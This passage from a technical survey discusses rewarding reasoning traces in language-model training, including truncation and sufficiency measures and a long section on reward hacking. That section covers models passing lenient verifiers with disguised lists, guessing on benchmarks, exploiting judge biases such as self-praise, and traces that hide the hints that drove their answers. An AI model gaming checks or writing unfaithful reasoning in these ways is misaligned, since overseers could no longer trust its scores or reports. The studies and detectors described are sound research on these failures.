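| DeepSeek-R1's, tidied by another model | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| The trained teacher's | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| The same, without the minimum and maximum | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
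| The same, without the divergence penalty | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

Without the penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and students that copied its explanations did worse than before training. Without the minimum and maximum, its explanations grew to nearly twice the length of R1's.

The lead over R1's traces is modest, and on AIME it is one problem out of 30. But this teacher has seven billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. The reward also predicted which traces would produce more accurate students. Before the teacher's reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained one student on each rank. The correlation between rank and the students' accuracy was above 0.89.

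These results weaken the general case against imitation. Every student here copied its traces token by token, and a short run of ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting model reached an average of only 40.8%. The gains came from choosing traces that worked for the student. The method still depends on R1, because the teacher and the student that supplied the reward had both first trained on R1's traces. It also needs a solution to every training problem, and its penalty can't distinguish a leak from an original idea. For example, the student might give a suggestion to collect a cot from a nearby branch as low a probability as it gives "Leeds".

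### Reasoning gain

The student can also write the reasoning while the teacher reads it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPOD*, short for On-Policy Omni Distillation, combine the skills of three teachers, for text, images and audio, in one student. Part of the student's reward is the reasoning gain

$$B = \log \pi_T(a^\star \mid x, z) - \log \pi_T(a^\star \mid x),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the probability that the relevant teacher gives to the correct answer $a^\star$, with and without the student's trace $z$. If the trace raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is 1.1. The method limits the gain to between −2 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.2 before adding it to the other rewards.

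The student earns this reward even when its own final answer is wrong. A trace that goes wrong only near the end can therefore score higher than one that was wrong from the start, whereas an outcome reward would score both the same. Removing the reasoning gain lowered average accuracy on twelve benchmarks from 70.8% to 69.2%, but Zhao and colleagues ran each version only once. All the training questions had answers that a program could check.

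### When the trace gives away the answer

How much a leaked answer matters depends on whether the model writing the reasoning was given that answer. Cetin and colleagues' teacher was given the solution, so it could repeat it without reasoning. TraceLift's planner and the student in *OPOD* can leak only an answer they have worked out or guessed.

A trace can still give away the answer. In one of TraceLift's mathematics case studies, the trace adds up a runner's weekly hours and ends with the division 60/6 = 10, so the executor only has to copy the 10. The reasoning is correct, but the uplift then mostly measures whether the planner got the answer right, which an outcome reward measures too. The rubric discourages traces that give away the answer, but only for programming tasks. On an open-ended task, the equivalent would be a plan that contains the whole reply.

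*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them more easily. It penalizes a rewrite that makes the correct answer easier for a judge model to predict by more than a set threshold. Good reasoning also makes the answer easier to predict, so the threshold has to separate help from leakage. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a tutor on how much its student improves, instead has a judge check whether the tutor hands over the solution or leaves the student only trivial work. That criterion would suit the shop better than a test for copied text, because a plan can determine what a reply says without quoting it.

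Earlier research on explanations also addressed this problem. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) measures how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first model's output. It separates explanations that give away the output from those that don't, and averages the benefit over the two groups. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging solves the problem and instead withholds the explanations at test time. It warns that an explainer and a reader trained together can settle on a code, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". TraceLift's frozen executor can't learn such a code. Cetin and colleagues' student models also pass the stricter test of working without explanations, since they answer new questions without a teacher's help.

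*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that this problem persists. When researchers hid the meaning of the categories, just naming the predicted category beat every explanation method they tested.

### Useful to the reader

Measuring uplift can reveal when a trace doesn't change what the executor does, which reading the trace can't. For example, if an executor offers every customer an express replacement, the offer will appear with and without the trace, so the trace gets no credit for it.

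But this is evidence about the executor, and the planner may have chosen its plan for other reasons. It might choose express replacements because they were common in its training data, and mention the due date only because the executor writes better replies when the plan includes a reason. The due date would then affect the reply without having affected the choice of remedy. Cetin and colleagues' teacher has the solution before it starts writing, so its explanation can't be a record of how it reached the solution, though it may be an excellent way to reach it.

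Han and colleagues also had their trained planners answer mathematics problems without the executor. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.2% after TraceLift and 65.6% after execution-only training, so its reasoning had not become useful only to another model. This doesn't establish that the planner used its written reasoning, since training may also have improved its ability to answer directly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a trace is sufficient for an outside verifier and whether it affects the answer of the model that wrote it.

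## An experiment on whether rewarded reasoning is used

A model's answer may be determined before it writes its reasoning trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a Stanford paper, tests for this by cutting traces short and making the model answer early. If the answer is as likely after the first line as after the last, the lines in between did nothing to produce it. The paper also tests whether another model can work out the answer from the trace alone. It runs both tests before and after RLVR to see whether rewarding correct answers makes models use the reasoning they write.

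### Cutting a trace short

The truncation test follows the probability of a single answer, the one the model eventually gives. Write $p_k$ for that probability when the model has the question and the first $k$ tokens of its trace, and $p_T$ for the probability after the full trace. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is the average gap between the two:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

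The gap is a Jensen–Shannon divergence. It treats each probability as a coin that lands on either "this answer" or "some other answer", and compares the two coins. If $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of a coin, then

$$\text{JS}(p_k, p_T) = H\!\left(\frac{p_k + p_T}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_k) + H(p_T)}{2}.$$

This is 0 if the probabilities are equal, and 1 if one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The table applies it to three invented traces, each cut at three points:

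| Trace | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ (full trace) | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer from the start | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The answer emerges gradually | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| The answer appears only at the end | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

In the middle row, the three divergences are 0.531, 0.147 and 0, which average 0.226. The bottom row scores highest, but its reasoning isn't necessarily better. The test leaves the answer in the trace, so a model could get the same score by rambling and then stating a guess in the last line.

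To measure the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), a program deletes exact copies of the answer from the trace, and a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, follows the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For a question about rotating a grid of numbers, a trace that only explains the procedure scores 0, because the verifier doesn't have the grid when the question is removed, while a trace that writes out the grid after every operation scores 1.

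The Stanford team call this score permissive, since a trace can leave out steps and still pass. It may be more permissive than they intended, because the formula doesn't check whether the verifier's answer matches the model's and, taken literally, gives a score of 1 if the verifier finds no answer either time. Replacing the verifier with GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.97), but changing the verifier doesn't make the formula any stricter.

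### Forty kinds of puzzle

The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of over 100 puzzle generators with automatic scoring. The team picked 40, including rotating grids, counting the 1s in a binary number, small sudokus and sorting words. They mostly chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B could already solve some of the time. They trained that model with GRPO on 20,000 problems for each task, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B. None of these models had been trained with RLVR before.

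For Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. These results show that RLVR is unreliable at producing traces that models use, but not that it generally does harm, since neither measure fell on most tasks. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means that cutting the trace barely affected the answer.

The traces for these tasks were often vague. On one grid task, the trained model's answers had improved, but it listed the operations it would perform without writing down a grid. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, Llama3.2-3B's trace ended up as "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. That trace would pass a structural check for format collapse.

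The team then trained separate models to answer with no trace at all. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about five points more accurate on average than the ones that reasoned. On tasks where either measure ended high, the reasoning models did better by 18 points. If a model learns to count bits just as well without a trace, it didn't need the trace. This is the most convincing result in the paper because it doesn't depend much on the details of either measure.

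Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, probably because a model can't make such large gains without using its written reasoning, so the outcome reward has to favour traces that help produce the answer. Competition mathematics fits this explanation. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

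A trace can be useful to the model and clear to a verifier but still be wrong. One MATH problem asks for the area of the region where $y \geq |x|$ and $y \leq 3 - |x|$. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model's trace wrongly describes it as a triangle with corners at $(-3, 3)$, $(3, 3)$ and $(1.5, 1.5)$, which happens to have the same area. The team present this trace as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning. It is clearer, and a verifier could follow it to 4.5 without seeing the question.

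### Starting from a few expert traces

One way to improve the traces was to copy some good ones first. The team took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, and had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write traces for them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the text of the traces but not the answers, and then ran RLVR as before. The table gives approximate scores at the end of RLVR:

| Expert traces copied | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
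|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the expert traces, and reached between 50% and 63% with larger sets of them.

These results are hard to reconcile with a blanket case against imitation. Two copied traces did more for the model's reasoning than 20,000 problems with an outcome reward. Both measures had fallen under the outcome reward alone, but they rose under the same reward once the model had some good traces to start from. This agrees with Kong and colleagues' account, in which reinforcement learning can only strengthen steps that the model already produces occasionally.

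The choice of traces probably mattered. The team prompted o3-mini to write as if teaching a student and to make sure that a verifier could follow the steps to the same answer. o3-mini was therefore aiming for something close to sufficiency in the traces the student copied. The team didn't try copying vaguer traces of the same length, so some of the gain may come from writing more. In their smallest model, longer traces scored higher on both measures.

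Imitation looks better in these results than in those for MOCC-R1, where a counselling model trained with SFT on traces often ignored its own plans. The difference may be due to the tasks. A worked grid puzzle ends with the finished grid, which the model only has to copy into its answer, while turning a counselling plan into a reply is harder.

### Rewarding the two measures

The other remedy needs no expert. The team added one of the two scores to the outcome reward:

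$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \quad\text{or}\quad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

To save computation, the researchers cut each trace at ten points instead of at every token. Weights of 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR, including in three further runs with the causal importance reward. On tasks the model could hardly do, neither reward reliably improved accuracy, since neither contains information about how to solve the puzzle.

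A model can raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace. The verifier then always has the question, so its two answers will tend to agree whether or not the trace contains any reasoning. The team therefore also scored the traces with a stricter version of the measure, which deletes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. These scores also rose, so the models had learned more than to repeat the question.

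The bottom row of the table of invented traces shows a loophole in causal importance, and one published example looks like a case of it. The task is to find how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model trained with the causal importance reward fills two lists with numbers such as 992 and 210, without calculating any of them, and then gives 557 as the answer. Nobody could guess 557 from the earlier lines, so the trace would probably score well.

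#### A retest

A different group found more cases of this. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of logic and number puzzles with several rewards, including both Stanford rewards, and tested it on five other kinds. They also gave the model hints towards wrong answers, such as a claim that a professor had said the answer was 32. When the model switched to the hinted answer, a judge checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint.

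| Reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Average trace length | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 37.0% | 1,331 tokens | 20.2% |
| Outcome only | 41.8% | 1,890 tokens | 18.8% |
| Plus causal importance | 34.2% | 316 tokens | 10.7% |
| Plus sufficiency | 43.8% | – | 13.3% |
| Plus scrambled order | 46.8% | 1,762 tokens | 34.0% |

The causal importance reward made traces much shorter, and a model judge rated only 31% of their steps informative, compared with 52% after outcome-only training. Yu and colleagues argue that cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning. A model may therefore raise its score by writing a trace with little useful information, because its answer is then closer to a guess and more likely to change wherever the trace is cut. The traces also became less faithful by the hint test, even though the reward was meant to tie answers to reasoning.

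The Stanford models, by contrast, wrote more concrete steps and calculations under the same kind of reward. They may have had more room to improve, since many of their traces began as a vague sentence or two, while Gemma's were already long. The loss of accuracy also depended on the training data. When Yu and colleagues trained on the number puzzles alone, accuracy was 43.4% with the causal importance reward and 39.2% with the outcome reward.

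Their own reward shuffles the steps of the trace and keeps all of them:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}_j),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer, $s$ is the trace, and $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_M$ are shuffled versions of it. If the answer becomes less likely after shuffling, the order of the reasoning mattered. On a larger test with 500 puzzles of each kind, the lead over the outcome reward shrank from 5 points to 1.3. The result on hints is more impressive. But this reward also made the model more likely to go along with wrong hints and less likely to decline questions that have no answer. Yu and colleagues suspect that any reward for relying on the trace may do this, because a model that relies on its trace also relies on the mistakes in it.

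Shuffling the plan's steps wouldn't be a good test for the shop. The plan for the cot message is to say where the parcel is, acknowledge the due date and offer an express replacement. These steps work in almost any order, so a reply that depended entirely on the plan could still score close to 0.

### Truncation without a single answer

All these models were small, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, and the Stanford team trained each one on a single type of puzzle at a time. Larger models can do more without a written trace, but people also give them harder problems, so it isn't obvious which way the results would change. The bigger obstacle to using the truncation test for writing or counselling is that it tracks the probability of a particular answer, which is why Yu and colleagues chose puzzles with unique answers. If there are several good answers, a change in that probability may only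 mean that the model switched from one to another.

The shop could track the probability of the exact reply the model wrote, but the Jensen–Shannon formula breaks down on long texts. Suppose a reply to the cot message has 100 tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.5 without the plan and 0.6 with it. The probability of the whole reply is then about $10^{-30}$ without the plan and $10^{-22}$ with it. The plan makes the reply tens of millions of times more likely, but the formula treats both probabilities as zero.

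Averaging over tokens avoids this but creates another problem. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, examined reference answers for tasks such as revising a scientific paragraph, and found that typically only 2–3% of the tokens became more or less likely depending on the reasoning. If a plan raises five tokens of a 200-token reply from 0.2 to 0.8, the average rises by just 0.015. In one case, plain averaging preferred a trace that gave up on the revision to one that had mostly worked it out. Their reward therefore gives token $j$ the weight

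$$w_j = \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is how much the token's probability varies between sampled traces and $\omega$ sets how sharply the weights favour variable tokens. In the cot reply, "express" would get a high weight and "thank you" a low one. The shop could use the same weights in a truncation test.

In creative writing, a reward in *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. *OPERA* computes the log-probability of a reference text after each step of the trace. A step earns credit if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and the log-probability has gone up. The credit levels off as such steps accumulate, which discourages excessive reflection. A second reward compares whole outputs within a group by how probable they make the reference.

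Any rise earns the same reward, however small. Jiang and colleagues say this prevents reward hacking through random fluctuations, but it seems to encourage such hacking, because a tiny accidental rise earns as much as a real improvement. Removing this reward lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 8 points on one writing benchmark and by less than 2 on two others, and made no difference on a fourth. The reward also tracks a reference text instead of the model's own reply, so a step can earn credit for moving towards the reference story without affecting the story the model writes.

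#### Following a label instead

A simpler approach is to follow one feature of the reply, such as whether the model refuses or complies with a request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) did this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, using prompts that included harmful requests and harmless ones that models sometimes refuse by mistake. They sampled eight traces per prompt from four reasoning models, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight replies after each cut. They measured disagreement between the replies as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 if all eight agree.

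The models scored below 0.2 when they had only the first fifth of the trace, whereas coin flips would average 0.875. The rest of the trace therefore rarely changed the decision. This doesn't show whether the first fifth matters, so Ri and colleagues also compared replies with and without thinking. The majority decision stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts, which suggests that even free-text replies can depend very little on the long deliberation before them. But whether to refuse is an unusually simple choice, and a model may need its trace more when deciding what to say in an answer.

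Other experiments use different labels. *RFEval* (2026) labels each output by the position it takes and tests whether inserting contrary reasoning changes that position. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint into the trace and counts how many replies still include an expected item.

For the shop, the label could be whether the reply offers an express replacement. If 90% of replies do so with the full plan and 10% do so without it, using those shares as the probabilities in the Jensen–Shannon formula gives a gap of 0.53. The shop could also delete one line of the plan, such as the promise to say where the parcel is, and count how many replies still mention the location. If nearly all of them do, the reply would have passed a check for following the plan even though it didn't need that line.

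Sampling 50 replies at each of ten cuts takes 500 replies per trace, or 4,000 for a GRPO group of eight traces. That is manageable for an occasional audit but a lot of computation for a reward. Someone also has to choose the labels, and a test that looks only for explicit replacements would miss a plan that made the reply kinder.

Comparing whole replies avoids choosing a label. *Project Ariadne* (2026) measures how similar in meaning an agent's answers are before and after a change to its reasoning. In one example, researchers forced the agent to start from the premise that humans are not warming the climate, and its final answer was almost identical to the original (similarity 0.97). The paper treats this as a sign that the reasoning is only a justification. However, a good reasoner should also recover from a false premise and reach the same answer, so a better test would remove sound reasoning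 instead of adding bad reasoning. Similarity scores also need a baseline, because even two replies sampled after the same trace will differ.

A judge could instead score the quality of the output, as in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), which studies models that reason before drawing a picture. Pictures scored 1.27 with the model's own 131-word reasoning and 0.83 when filler replaced it, slightly below the baseline of 0.88. They scored 1.24 with a single sentence from another model that had never seen the image generator. The pictures clearly depended on the text in the reasoning block, but that text didn't have to be the model's own reasoning. The shop might find the same if it replaced a long trace about the cot with "Offer express delivery before the 14th."

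#### Where to cut

Cutting a trace also puts the model in an unfamiliar position. In tests on puzzles, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts between sentences and adds a phrase that makes the model state its final answer. There is no equivalent phrase for a customer reply, so the model may keep planning inside the reply. It may also write a worse reply just because its plan broke off, as Lù and Reddy suspected of their web agents. Cutting between the items of a plan would help, and so would comparing the reply with one written from a complete but shorter plan.

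Sufficiency would be easier to adapt. A verifier could write one reply from the plan alone and another from the plan and the customer's message, and a judge could check whether both make the same offer. The stricter version is more of a problem because it deletes anything that restates the question, which in the shop's case includes the due date and the stalled tracking page. A grounding check rewards those same statements, and without them the plan gives no reason for choosing express delivery.

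## Models that pass the check without the intended reasoning

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The loopholes described in earlier sections, such as preplans that already contain the solution and traces padded with supported steps, mostly follow from the reward formulas. Few of the experiments counted how often models used them. Counting is easier on tasks with exact answers, because researchers can run a stricter check on the same outputs and see which pass only the lenient one.

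### Lists that pass for rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to infer a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", and write it as a short logic program.

A correct rule can take many forms, so the usual verifier runs the rule on the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing the model's text with a reference. It accepts the rule if it picks out all the eastbound trains and no others. This is a functional check, much like running unit tests on a program. But a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes, even though it can't classify a new train and a model can write it without inferring anything.

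Some outputs were plain lists, and others were lists written as rules, with conditions that named individual cars. Helff and colleagues read the disguised lists as a sign that training also encourages concealment. But the instructions asked for a rule, so the model may only have been trying to follow the format.

Their test for telling rules from lists renames every train and car, keeps colours, lengths and other attributes the same, and runs the verifier again on the model's original output. A rule about red cars still works, but a list fails because the names in it no longer exist. The test needs only the output, so it works on models whose traces and weights are secret.

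The table shows results for some of the models. The hardest of the four tiers has 250 puzzles.

| Model | Genuine rules, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 368 |
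| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 0 |

The usual verifier would have given GPT-5 nano about 77% on the hardest tier and GPT-5, the stronger model, about 50%. But GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for only 3% of the puzzles.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to RLVR, because none of the eight models they class as trained without it took one. That conclusion is somewhat too strong. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, three of the eight RLVR entries also had no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the total. The two large OLMo models make a better comparison. OLMo-3 took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same kind of training, took 13. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts, but it produced many more genuine rules too.

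The strongest evidence comes from a training experiment. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, with the usual verifier for one and the renaming verifier for the other. They scored both copies with both verifiers, on a scale up to 10. For the copy trained with the usual verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the usual score kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. This was one run of each on one kind of puzzle, but only the verifier differed, so the lenient check very probably caused the shortcuts. (A gap near zero means that the model wasn't writing lists. It doesn't mean that the model got better at finding rules.)

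Renaming works because names can't matter to the rule. The shop could test its judge similarly, by changing something in a reply that shouldn't matter and grading it again. If deleting a sentence that describes the reply as thorough lowers the grade, the judge was giving some credit for self-praise. Someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant, though. Logic settles this for the puzzles, but in a reply to an anxious customer, tone may be part of the quality.

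### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

That decision is hard even in mathematics. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the correct answer by guessing, searching or recalling it instead of deriving it. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates their size and tests nearby numbers until it finds them. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory, but many people would call it a sensible method.

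A panel of model judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of eleven models, GPT-4.1 had the largest share of correct answers flagged on the harder problems (44.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest (8.2%).

Ren and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts experts confirmed in a sample of 300 solutions. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. With those error rates, it would overstate any true rate below about 30%, because false alarms would outnumber misses. False alarms are probably rarer on ordinary solutions, since the experts' sample contained extra suspicious ones.

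An experiment with prompts suggests the shortcuts inflated scores. The strictest prompt required three models to name their method before solving the problem, forbade guessing, and let them give up. The shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly gave up where they would otherwise have guessed.

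Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR causes this by encouraging guessing, because when the reward depends only on matching the answer, a lucky guess earns as much as a derivation. They ran no training experiment, and their comparison of successive model versions gives mixed support. The rate fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, but rose from 20.4% in Claude Opus 4.7 to 35.2% in Opus 4.8.

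### Detecting a shortcut from its effort

Renaming and expert judging are both ways to check what the model wrote. Another clue is how much of its reasoning the model needed. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that using a loophole is usually easier than doing the task, so a model that uses one can earn the reward from an early part of its trace.

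The TRACE detector cuts the reasoning trace at several points, forces an answer at each, and measures the average reward. Suppose the cuts come at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the trace. A model that solves the problem by reasoning through it might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, for an average of 0.36. A model that uses a loophole might earn 0.8 at the first cut and 1 at the rest, for an average of 0.96. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of the trace kept, and TRACE flags a response whose score is higher than the model's average score before training.

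The Stanford truncation test in the previous section is similar to TRACE, but it measures the probability of the model's own final answer. TRACE measures the reward, so it also detects a model whose early answers differ from its final one but use the same loophole.

The team planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. Some prompts contained the answer, and some verifiers accepted certain wrong answers. For comparison, a larger model judged whether each trace showed signs of cheating. The table gives F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flagged. The cheating model had three billion parameters, and its prompts contained the answer.

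| Task | TRACE | Model that reads the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | near 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Programming | 0.6 | below 0.1 |

The reader did badly because the traces looked like ordinary work. In one trace, the model worked through the problem, made a mistake, and arrived at the leaked answer. In mathematics, the reader mostly relied on such errors. In programming, the model justified its solution so smoothly that the reader noticed nothing. The reader did better when using the leaked answer required a calculation, because the model then had to write the calculation down. The two methods catch different cases.

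TRACE has limits that matter for open-ended tasks. A question the model can answer at once, or guess from a list of options, gets a high score without cheating, and so does an easy question with a needlessly long trace. The cot message is probably that easy. A fluent model could write an acceptable reply from the first line of its plan, so a high score would only mean that it didn't need the rest. The detector also assumes the model wasn't using loopholes before training, and the experiments tested only planted loopholes.

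Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a model penalised for high scores during training would learn to earn the reward only from its full trace while still using the loophole. They didn't test this, but the retest of the causal importance reward gives a reason for caution. That reward also favours traces that the model needs until late, and in the retest it produced short traces with little information in them.

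### Gains from rewards that ignore correctness

Training can also raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to the check. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on counting puzzles whose answers were single whole numbers. One run rewarded correct answers. Two control runs kept the same prompts and settings but changed the reward. The format run rewarded any output that stated a final answer before the length limit, whether or not the answer was correct. The random run assigned rewards by coin flip.

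| Reward | Accuracy on 300 test problems |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% |
| Correct answer | 78.7% |
| Format only | 63.7% |
| Random | 47.7% |

These figures come from always taking the most likely next token. Measured this way, only the reward for correct answers improved performance, and the random reward clearly reduced it. GRPO rescales the scores it gets, so random rewards can produce training updates as large as those from informative rewards.

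The format run looks much better with random sampling. Averaged over eight samples per problem, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3% under a reward that didn't depend on whether the answer was correct. The models trained on correctness reached 70.1–77.1%, so the format reward alone produced between half and two-thirds of their gain. The untrained model stated an explicit answer in only 77% of its samples, compared with 99% after the format run. Apparently it had been marked wrong on some problems it could solve because it didn't always state its answer.

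Each control is a single run on one artificial task and one model, so the exact numbers could easily shift. Even so, the controls make a gain from a functional check hard to interpret by itself. If the shop rewards its model for following plans and the replies improve, the model may only have learned to finish its replies. To test this, the shop would need a control run that rewards any complete plan and reply. A second control could shuffle the judge's real scores among the samples for each message, which keeps the spread of the rewards but removes their connection with the traces.

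The experiments in earlier sections partly meet this standard. GRACE and MOCC-R1 each compared their full reward with one that already had a format term, so better formatting is unlikely to explain the extra gain, but neither tried shuffled scores. R2-Write's process reward added 1.6 points on WritingBench. A difference of that size needs repeated runs to confirm, because in Chaudhry's experiments, evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

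The counselling study did not compare GRPO with SFT on the student's own best outputs, but the main experiment in Chaudhry's paper provides evidence on this comparison. On 73 counting problems of suitable difficulty, GRPO reached 77.8% on the test and SFT on the model's correct samples reached 66.9%, averaged over three seeds. Drawing new samples from the improved model in three rounds raised SFT to 70.1%. So GRPO did more here than select good outputs. But the SFT data came mostly from easy problems, and Chaudhry notes that other studies, which kept drawing new samples throughout training, found filtered SFT competitive with GRPO.

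### Judges and rubrics that reward surface features

None of the tests so far fully applies to the cot reply, where the verifier is a model judge, often using a rubric (a list of criteria). *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many such judges, including leading models, can give a positive verdict to superficial text with no relevant content.

To see what training does with such a weakness, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one on purpose. Their reward was

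$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the output has a certain surface feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Because the team recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the model began to work for the bonus.

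They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on general instructions and on health questions. In six of the eight settings, the model found the feature and used it more and more, while the clean score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. A bonus of 0.5 is large, so these results show the effect of a strong bias but don't measure how biased ordinary judges are.

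The hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin earlier when the feature was already common in good outputs, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the quality. This is a concern for the shop because good replies to upset customers often contain an apology. A judge that slightly favors apologies could teach the model to apologize too much, and could do so quite early in training.

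#### A better judge, the same rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges without planted biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to mark which criteria each answer met. They checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies that was not used in training.

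Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science. The weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's stopped.

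Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. If a criterion for the cot reply requires both the parcel's location and the new delivery date, a judge may give credit for the location alone. It may give credit for explaining that express delivery would arrive before the due date when the reply only implies this. Or it may accept a general remark about delivery options as an offer of an express replacement. A plan-following judge has to make the same decisions when it compares a reply with a plan.

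A stronger judge isn't enough if the rubric leaves something out. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

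The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to checking correctness or avoiding faults. The model learned to include more, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this only as a correlation. The rubric-free verdicts also come from models, which are usually suspected of favoring long answers, but these judges preferred the untrained model's shorter ones.

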